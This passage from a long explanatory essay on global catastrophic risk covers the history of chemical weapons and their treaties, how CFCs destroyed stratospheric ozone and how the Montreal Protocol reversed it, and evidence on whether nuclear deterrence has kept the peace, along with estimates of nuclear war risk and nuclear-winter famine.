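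Synthetic nitrogen has therefore probably made famine from ordinary crop failures less likely, while making the aftermath of a rare global disaster deadlier.

### Gas in the two world wars

On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium under Haber's direction. Haber thought such weapons were more humane because they would shorten the war, but the other armies soon had gas too, and the war lasted another three and a half years.

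By common estimates, gas caused about 1.3 million casualties and 90,000 deaths in the First World War, although the Russian figures are especially uncertain. Those deaths were roughly 1 per cent of all military deaths in the war. Masks improved quickly, and gas became better at disabling soldiers than at killing them. About 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, compared with roughly a quarter of Americans hit by bullets or shells.

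Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) traces mustard gas from a laboratory accident in 1913 to the battlefield in 1917 and an international ban in 1925. The ban was weaker than the newsletter suggests in calling it a quick success for international cooperation. The Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

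All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons or soon acquired them, yet they hardly used them against one another. Historians have several explanations:

- **Fear of retaliation.** Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it against China, and neither victim could reply in kind.
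- **Limited military value.** Gas slows an advancing army, which has to cross the ground it has contaminated, and the German army still relied on horses, which were hard to protect.
- **Moral and legal restraint.** Many politicians and officers found gas repugnant, and so their armies prepared for it half-heartedly. President Roosevelt publicly promised that the United States would not use it first.

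Fear of retaliation best explains the choice of victims. It doesn't easily explain why Hitler did not order a gas attack in 1945, when he already faced total defeat. By then Germany had also lost control of the air, and some of his subordinates opposed using gas. Limited military value doesn't fully explain the restraint either, because the crowded Normandy beaches would have been an obvious target in 1944. The restraint probably had several causes, and any one of them might have failed in a different war.

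The Nazis murdered well over two million people, most of them Jews, in extermination camps with poison gas from a commercial pesticide and engine exhaust. This was by far the deadliest use of poison gas in history, but it depended on a state that could imprison its victims and force them into sealed rooms.

### The treaty and its violations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, went much further than the Geneva Protocol. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, requires states to destroy the ones they have, and gives inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to military sites and chemical factories. The convention has 193 member states, not including Egypt, Israel and North Korea.

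Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of this declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors could verify the destruction of declared stocks, but a government could still hide some of its weapons. Russia announced in 2017 that it had finished destroying its chemical weapons. The following year, attackers used a nerve agent of Soviet origin against a former Russian spy in England, and Britain held the Russian state responsible.

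Syria shows the same problem on a larger scale. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed between several hundred and more than 1,400 people. Syria then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But international investigators attributed a series of chlorine and sarin attacks between 2014 and 2018 to government forces, and several mustard gas attacks to Islamic State.

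Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor agreed to cooperate with the OPCW. Inspectors began visiting sites in 2025. The organisation believes more than 100 locations may have been involved in the old programme, several times the number Assad's government declared. Checking them and destroying whatever remains is likely to take years. In Ukraine, the OPCW has found riot-control gas in samples from the front line. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use such gas but bans it in warfare.

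### Why chemical weapons never threatened the world

The armies of the First World War used about 125,000 tonnes of chemical agents, or around 1.4 tonnes for each death the agents caused. At that rate, killing 80 million people would take about 110 million tonnes, some 1,500 times the stockpiles that states later declared. The calculation overstates the difficulty, because nerve agents are far more poisonous than the chemicals used then and most civilians have no masks. But even a much deadlier chemical thins out as it spreads and, unlike a germ, can't reproduce, so an attacker would have to repeat the effort in city after city while the survivors took shelter or fled.

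The deadliest accident at an industrial plant also did local damage. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and drifted over the crowded neighbourhoods around it. More than half a million people breathed the gas. The state government counted 3,787 deaths, while estimates that include later deaths from injuries range from about 15,000 to 25,000. Even at the upper estimate, it would take 3,200 such disasters within ten years to kill 1 per cent of humanity. The gas did its damage within a few miles of the factory, unlike CFCs, the refrigerant chemicals that spread through the whole atmosphere and harmed the ozone layer.

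## CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. They aren't flammable or poisonous, but they destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins roughly 10 miles up. Ozone there absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise damage skin, eyes and crops. Nobody suspected the danger until more than forty years after CFCs came into use.

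### A safer refrigerant

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who worked for General Motors, began looking for a safer gas. Two years later he demonstrated one, a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), to other chemists by inhaling some of it and blowing out a candle. By 1974 companies were making more than 800,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs a year.

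The refrigerants that CFCs replaced killed people one household at a time, so replacing them did almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. Cheap refrigeration did more to reduce it, by keeping food and vaccines from spoiling, but ammonia and other gases could have provided much of that refrigeration.

### The prediction of 1974

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock detected a CFC in the air over remote parts of the Atlantic. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what would eventually happen to it. CFCs barely react with anything in the lower atmosphere and don't wash out in rain, so Molina and Rowland concluded that the molecules must drift upwards until something destroyed them. They described what would follow in a paper in *Nature* in 1974:

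1. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule.
2. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), which leaves chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
3. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then react with another ozone molecule. It is a catalyst, meaning that it speeds up the reaction without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. This is how a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can thin the whole ozone layer. The process starts and stops slowly, since some CFCs survive in the atmosphere for about a century.

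An earlier environmental dispute helped Molina and Rowland. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist in Stockholm, had already shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, which raised fears about the exhaust from planned fleets of supersonic airliners. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending Crutzen the paper before publication and visiting him in Stockholm that April. According to ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen*, he immediately modeled how much ozone would disappear if CFC use continued.

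The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries restricted them. But the scientific case for further restrictions then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the world's ozone, and by 1984 it had cut the estimate to between 2 and 4 per cent.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was falling steeply every spring. The October average had dropped by about a third since the 1960s. The award speech for the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Crutzen, Molina and Rowland shared, called the ozone hole "completely unexpected" (*Award ceremony speech*).

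The models had left out reactions that occur in extreme cold. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which don't attack ozone. Over Antarctica in winter, strong winds circle the pole and cut off the air inside from warmer air to the north. Once the temperature falls below about −80°C, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles turn these compounds into chlorine gas (*The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*). When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms.

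Those atoms attack ozone as in step 2, but the low Antarctic sun produces too few free oxygen atoms for step 3. Instead, two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair, releasing both chlorine atoms. The 1974 theory was therefore right that chlorine destroys ozone, but it did not predict where and when the worst damage would occur.

### The Montreal Protocol

Two months before Farman's paper appeared, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits. The Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to stop increasing their use of halons, related bromine compounds used to put out fires.

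Those cuts were too small, because CFCs last so long that chlorine would have kept building up in the stratosphere even at half the old rate of production. But governments had agreed to review the limits regularly, and aircraft measurements over Antarctica soon confirmed that chlorine was causing the hole. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to create a fund to help poorer countries switch. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

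Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Production and use of the chemicals it controls have fallen by more than 99 per cent, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. Many users switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 therefore limits HFCs too, and should reduce warming by about 0.4 to 0.5°C by 2100 (Tehran Times' *MOP38*).

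### The world without controls

Ozone is a rare case where scientists understand the system well enough to simulate the counterfactual in detail. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) models a world in which nobody restricted ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year.

In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone is lost by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar ozone holes last all year. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere stays steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years because the air there becomes cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning ultraviolet light in the northern mid-latitudes have more than doubled.

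Plants would have suffered too. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) estimated that stronger ultraviolet light and a hotter climate would have left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soils by the end of this century. That is roughly 30 to 60 years of carbon dioxide emissions at today's rate, enough to add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how strongly ultraviolet light stunts plant growth. CFCs also trap heat themselves, which would have added about another 1.7°C by 2100. Both effects would have added to the warming from coal and oil.

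The results of both studies depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* confirms that Young and colleagues also used 3 per cent a year, and Newman and Oman worked on both papers, so the second study is not an independent check on the first. The table starts from production in 1987 and shows how much the assumed rate matters.

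| Growth in production per year | Annual production in 2065, compared with 1987 | Total made over the 78 years, in years of 1987 production |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The same | 78 |
| 1% | 2.2 times | 117 |
| 3% | 10 times | 301 |

With 3 per cent annual growth, total CFC production is almost four times what it would be with flat production, and half of it comes in the last 20 years or so. The most dramatic results, such as the tropical collapse of the 2050s, therefore depend on decades of growth that might not have happened. Companies made about as much of the two main CFCs in 1987 as in 1974, although production had grown much faster than 3 per cent a year before 1974 and was rising again by the mid-1980s. Flat production would still have been dangerous, because chlorine would have kept accumulating for many decades and caused much of the same damage later.

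A bigger problem is that the simulations assume nobody reacts to the damage. Young said he hoped people would never have let things go as far as they do in his model (Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*). By the 2030s, sunburn and damaged crops would have been hard to ignore. Without the 1987 treaty, countries would probably have agreed to one ten or twenty years later, with a larger ozone hole, more skin cancer and a recovery well into the next century.

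It is also unclear whether the simulated world would have met the threshold for a global catastrophe. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Even a worldwide toll many times larger would fall well short of 80 million deaths in ten years, because it would be spread over generations. Reaching that number would probably require food production to collapse from the combination of extra heat and ultraviolet damage to crops and fisheries, and neither simulation estimates harvests. Unrestricted CFCs clearly created a tail risk, but nobody has shown how large it was.

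### Skill and luck

Molina and Rowland used laboratory chemistry alone to identify the danger CFCs posed to the ozone layer, years before anyone could measure the damage. Governments then signed a treaty while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole, and tightened it as the evidence improved. Few people expected this to go so smoothly. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, said he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did (NASA Earth Observatory).

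Economic conditions made CFCs much easier to phase out. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs were a minor part of DuPont's business, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Spray cans could use propane or butane, which were already cheap. Countries have paid around $5 billion into the fund for poorer countries since 1991, a small sum for a worldwide change in industry.

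In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky that industry developed CFCs instead of bromine compounds. Atom for atom, bromine destroys about 60 times as much ozone as chlorine, because sunlight quickly breaks up the compounds that would otherwise hold it in inactive forms, and it can do serious damage without polar clouds. Crutzen thought that bromine compounds would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

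How close the world came to a refrigerator industry based on bromine is debatable. It was never very likely, because bromine is scarcer and more expensive than chlorine, which gave manufacturers a good commercial reason to prefer CFCs. But that reason had nothing to do with ozone. Midgley's demonstration tested for known dangers, and before 1974 nobody had considered what either element would do in the stratosphere. If the cheaper element had also been the more destructive one, no safety test of the time would have revealed it.

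The timing was fortunate too. Lovelock did not invent the detector that could find CFCs at such low concentrations until the late 1950s. The British had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs, and without that record Farman would have had no earlier readings to compare his with.

### Recovery and the illegal CFC-11

Ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if current policies continue (WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery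 trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in a single year is a poor measure of recovery because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum loss of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. It covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, after an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around the pole, prolonged the cold. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000 (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The 2026 hole was also shallower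 than other large holes, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing*.

Separating recovery from weather requires a longer record. In 2025 a team led by Peidong Wang and Susan Solomon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used models to work out how ozone should change, by month and altitude, as ozone-depleting chemicals decline. They then looked for that pattern in satellite measurements. By 2018 the match was strong enough for them to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the recovery was not a product of natural variation. This is better evidence than a small ozone hole in any one year, because weather is unlikely to produce the whole pattern.

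That same year, Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, and his colleagues reported that the decline of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, had slowed by about half after 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, so the most likely explanation was that factories were breaking the rules and making it secretly. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the extra emissions to eastern China, where manufacturers were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China increased inspections and prosecuted offenders, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back close to their earlier level. The source of the rest remains uncertain, partly because large areas of the world have no nearby monitoring station.

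Some of the illegal CFC-11 is still trapped in foam and will leak out for decades. Montzka said a large store of it could delay recovery by a few more years (South Sudan News Agency's *Scientists said the recovery of the ozone layer is back on track*).

Legal production also causes leaks. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues argue in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that these leaks are now delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

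## Nuclear weapons, deterrence and the absence of great-power war

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one can destroy a city. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. No country has used one in war since, and there has been no third world war.

Many people credit nuclear weapons with the absence of great-power war. If they are right, the weapons made another world war less likely but far deadlier if it comes. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much of the peace the weapons caused, how likely a nuclear war has been, and how many people it would kill.

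### Arsenals and arms control

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026, nine countries had about 12,187 warheads, and Russia and the United States owned roughly 86 per cent of them.

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that 9,745 of these warheads were available to armed forces, while the rest were old and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft that could carry them, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert.

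The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026)). China had about 620 warheads, 20 more than a year earlier, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

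New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept and called for a new treaty, which his administration wants to include China. China has refused. Russia has said it no longer considers itself bound by the old limits (Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*).

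Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), published by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, points out that their countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, and that negotiations on limits have still not begun. Trump said a deal would be very hard to reach (The Straits Times, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*).

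The end of New START probably does little to make the worst case worse, because existing arsenals could already destroy every large city in the United States and Russia. The loss of information about each other's forces may matter more. Under the treaty, each side declared its deployed forces and let the other inspect them. Military planners who have to guess tend to assume the worst, which could make striking first look more attractive in a crisis.

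### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis's 1986 article *The Long Peace* popularized that name for the period. He listed several causes of the peace, including the two-sided structure of the Cold War and the satellites that let each side watch the other. He also argued that nuclear weapons discourage war because they let every leader foresee its results. Europe's leaders did not know in 1914 how destructive the war would be, and Gaddis argued that they would probably have held back if a crystal ball had shown them the Europe of 1918.

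In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely. A government fighting with conventional weapons can hope to win with few losses, and many have hoped so wrongly. A government thinking of attacking a nuclear power can easily see that it could lose its own cities. The defender doesn't have to match the attacker's arsenal. It only needs enough warheads that would survive a surprise attack, which is the main reason for putting missiles on submarines.

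John Mueller, another political scientist, replied in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the peace would probably have held without nuclear weapons. He argued that the winners of the Second World War were broadly content with what they had, that Soviet leaders preferred supporting revolutions abroad to attacking the West directly, and that everyone remembered the destruction of six years of conventional war. He compared nuclear war to a fall from the fiftieth floor and conventional war to a fall from the fifth, because the first is worse but people who want to live avoid both.

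Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, which is an obvious problem for Mueller. He answered that the Second World War in Europe would not have happened without Hitler, an unusually reckless leader, and that nobody comparable ran a great power afterwards. That may be true, but a peace that depends on no such leader taking power again is fragile. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, though the prospect of losing Moscow or New York within an hour might restrain some leaders whom the memory of trench warfare would not.

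Deterrence has not prevented smaller wars. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although Israel very probably had nuclear weapons by then, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969. Pakistan sent soldiers into the Kargil district of Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, and the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes in May 2025. All of these conflicts stayed limited, which fits the theory that nuclear weapons discourage escalation, but most wars stay limited anyway.

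Nuclear weapons therefore probably contributed to the peace, especially during the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba, when leaders plainly feared them. Historical argument alone can't establish whether they reduced the chance of a third world war by a tenth or by nine-tenths.

### What the statistics of war can show

Another approach is to ask whether the long peace is unusual enough to need an explanation. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, argued in the mid-twentieth century that wars between states start at random, at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that larger wars are rarer but their number falls slowly as size increases. If the rate and the power law have stayed the same throughout, the long peace could be due to chance.

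Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He kept the year in which each war started but drew its size at random from the list of all 95 sizes. He repeated this many times to see what sequences of wars chance alone could produce.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) defines large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Yet about 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. Clauset estimated that the calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

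The 62 per cent is the chance of such a quiet stretch occurring anywhere in the record, but believers in deterrence predict one specifically after the invention of the bomb. There were 24 large wars over the 181 years. If each was equally likely to begin in any year, the chance that 5 or fewer would begin in the last 64 years is about 10 per cent. That is still weak evidence of a change, and it slightly overstates the case, because people chose the starting date knowing that two world wars had just ended. But it makes the long peace look more unusual than the simulations suggest.

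Any such test is weak because the distribution of war sizes is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large wars are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. In Clauset's fit, the probability that a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to x^−0.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. Wars that kill at least ten times as many soldiers are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that heights in the United States followed a similar distribution with the same average as today. Some 180 million people would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A visitor could meet people all day and still learn almost nothing about the heights of the tallest.

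The same problem applies to world wars. Clauset estimates that, if nothing has changed, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century. That implies about a 64 per cent chance of going 80 years without one. If nuclear weapons had made such a war impossible, the chance would be 100 per cent. Eighty years without such a war is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely under perfect deterrence as under no change, which should hardly sway anyone who started with a firm view.

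The statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. Their 2015 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covers 565 conflicts since AD 1, including civil wars and some mass killings by governments. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one are not unusual.

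That average combines periods with very different populations. Around AD 200, when there were roughly 200 million people, few wars could have killed 5 million. The Taiping Rebellion and both world wars, by contrast, began within 90 years of one another. When Cirillo and Taleb scaled each toll to today's population, the average gap fell to 35 years. More usefully, they found that past averages understate the danger, because even a two-thousand-year record can miss the largest wars. Among conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people today, the recorded average was about 18 million deaths, but they estimated the true average at about 37 million.

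In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at how readily countries fight as well as how many people they kill. He adjusted for opportunity, since two countries that can't reach each other can't easily go to war. He found that the rate at which countries started conflicts rose for nearly two centuries, then fell after the Cold War. The fall came more than forty years after the bomb appeared, which weakens the nuclear explanation. He also found no change in how likely small wars are to become huge ones, and attributed any apparent decline in severity to luck (Mershon Center).

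Other researchers do find a change. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked for a shift in the distribution of battle deaths across 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They used the whole distribution, including ordinary wars, while others concentrate on the extreme tail. The most likely date was 1950, the year the Korean War began, but this is uncertain. Hjort has said that the shift could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War (Apollon), and an earlier analysis by the same group put it at 1965 (PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*).

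In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan and colleagues (2019) used a method that allows for several changes. According to the University of York, they found one in the 1830s and another in roughly the last thirty years. They also report that Spagat and van Weezel, who compared wars before and after 1945 or 1950, could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war.

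These findings conflict less than they appear to. *Hemoclysm Working Paper* compares the studies and explains that Clauset and Braumoeller each fitted a power law to the wars before and after the Second World War and could not show that the slope had changed. Ordinary wars could have become less deadly without changing that slope. The peace may well be real for wars of the usual size, but the statistics provide very little evidence about the next giant war.

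None of these studies isolates wars between great powers, which are the wars nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent. The great powers fought one another at least seven times between 1815 and 1945, or about once every 19 years: in the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 that created modern Italy and Germany, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. The most recent war that might count is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953. At the earlier rate, the chance of no great-power war in the 73 years since then would be only about 2 per cent. This calculation is crude, because there were fewer great powers after 1945 and so fewer pairs that could fight. It is still better evidence of a real change than anything in the record of war sizes. It can't identify the cause, because nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as American dominance,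 the division of Europe and the memory of the worst war in history.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Any risk that nuclear weapons add has to be judged from wars that didn't happen. The most closely studied case is the Cuban missile crisis, which began on 14 October 1962, when an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted air strikes followed by an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

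Much of the danger came from what American leaders did not know. There were about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and they had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Soviet leaders had told their commander not to use them without permission, but the weapons had no technical locks to stop his men from doing so.

On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. The same day, American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it had a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of firing. Other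 veterans have disputed parts of that account.

The crisis ended the next day, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. Messages between the two governments had taken hours to arrive, so in 1963 they set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington.

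According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as 1 in 100. Part of the gap arises because Kennedy's estimate covered any war and Bundy's only nuclear war, but even people involved in the same discussions disagreed greatly about the risk.

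An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there was a 1 in 5 chance that Kennedy would have invaded, a 1 in 3 chance that Soviet troops would then have used a nuclear weapon, and a 1 in 2 chance that this would have led to full-scale nuclear war. The risk of full-scale nuclear war by this route was then 1 in 30. Halving each guess lowers it to 1 in 240, and nothing in the archives shows that the lower guesses are wrong.

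Kennedy and Khrushchev were both terrified of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and gave ground to avoid it, which supports the case for deterrence by showing that this fear restrains leaders. The crisis gives much less reason to think that fear would restrain submarine captains who have lost contact with home. Nuclear weapons had also caused the crisis, since Khrushchev would have had no missiles to send without them.

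### How likely is nuclear war?

The engineer Martin Hellman tried to turn such reasoning into an annual probability in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He put the chance of another crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at about 2 per cent a year, the chance that it would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war also at 10 to 50 per cent. Multiplying these gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance each year of a full-scale war that starts this way.

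Other estimates come from forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-term questions. It surveyed both kinds of forecaster about nuclear risk again in a study published in 2024. The annual figures in the table assume that the risk is spread evenly over the period.

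| Who made the estimate | What would happen | Median probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | Not applicable | 0.02–0.5% |
| Nuclear experts, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 4% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
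| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

These estimates are closer together than one might expect, but they are not independent, because everyone who made them knows about the same few crises and the same 81 years without a nuclear war. Hellman's first number is essentially one crisis divided by fifty years, and his other two are judgements. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100. People who choose to study nuclear war for a living may also be the ones who worry about it most.

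The historical record can rule out only the most pessimistic estimates of the risk of nuclear war. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 44 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 8 per cent. Annual risks of 0.5 per cent and 0.01 per cent are both compatible with this record.

Assuming a constant annual risk is also misleading, since most of the danger comes during crises. If leaders learned from the Cuban missile crisis, the average annual risk may be lower today than it was from 1945 to 1962. The growth of China's arsenal raises the risk, because three rivals have more ways to misread one another than two.

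### Famine after a nuclear war

In the early 1980s, scientists first proposed that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, in addition to the damage from blasts and fires. Burning cities would produce soot, and if enough of it rose above the clouds, rain could not wash it out. Sunlight would heat the dark particles and lift them higher, where they could block sunlight for years. Cold, dark summers would ruin harvests far from the fighting.

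In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of the resulting hunger. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the weather it produced to model crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could still feed. In the smallest war they studied, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, killing 27 million people directly and leaving 255 million without food by the end of the second year. In the largest, the United States, its allies and Russia use 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each. About 360 million people die directly, and more than 5 billion later starve because world crop production falls by about 90 per cent within a few years.

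The famine figures assume that international trade stops completely. This is pessimistic, though governments did restrict food exports during much smaller shocks. Xia and colleagues also left out the loss of fertilizer and fuel, which would make the famine worse, and adaptations such as planting hardier crops, which would make it less severe. The United States and Russia now deploy about 3,570 weapons between them, by Kristensen and colleagues' count. The largest war Xia and colleagues model uses more than that, so the two countries would have to bring some out of storage. Many of the warheads used would also hit missile silos in open country, where there is much less to burn.

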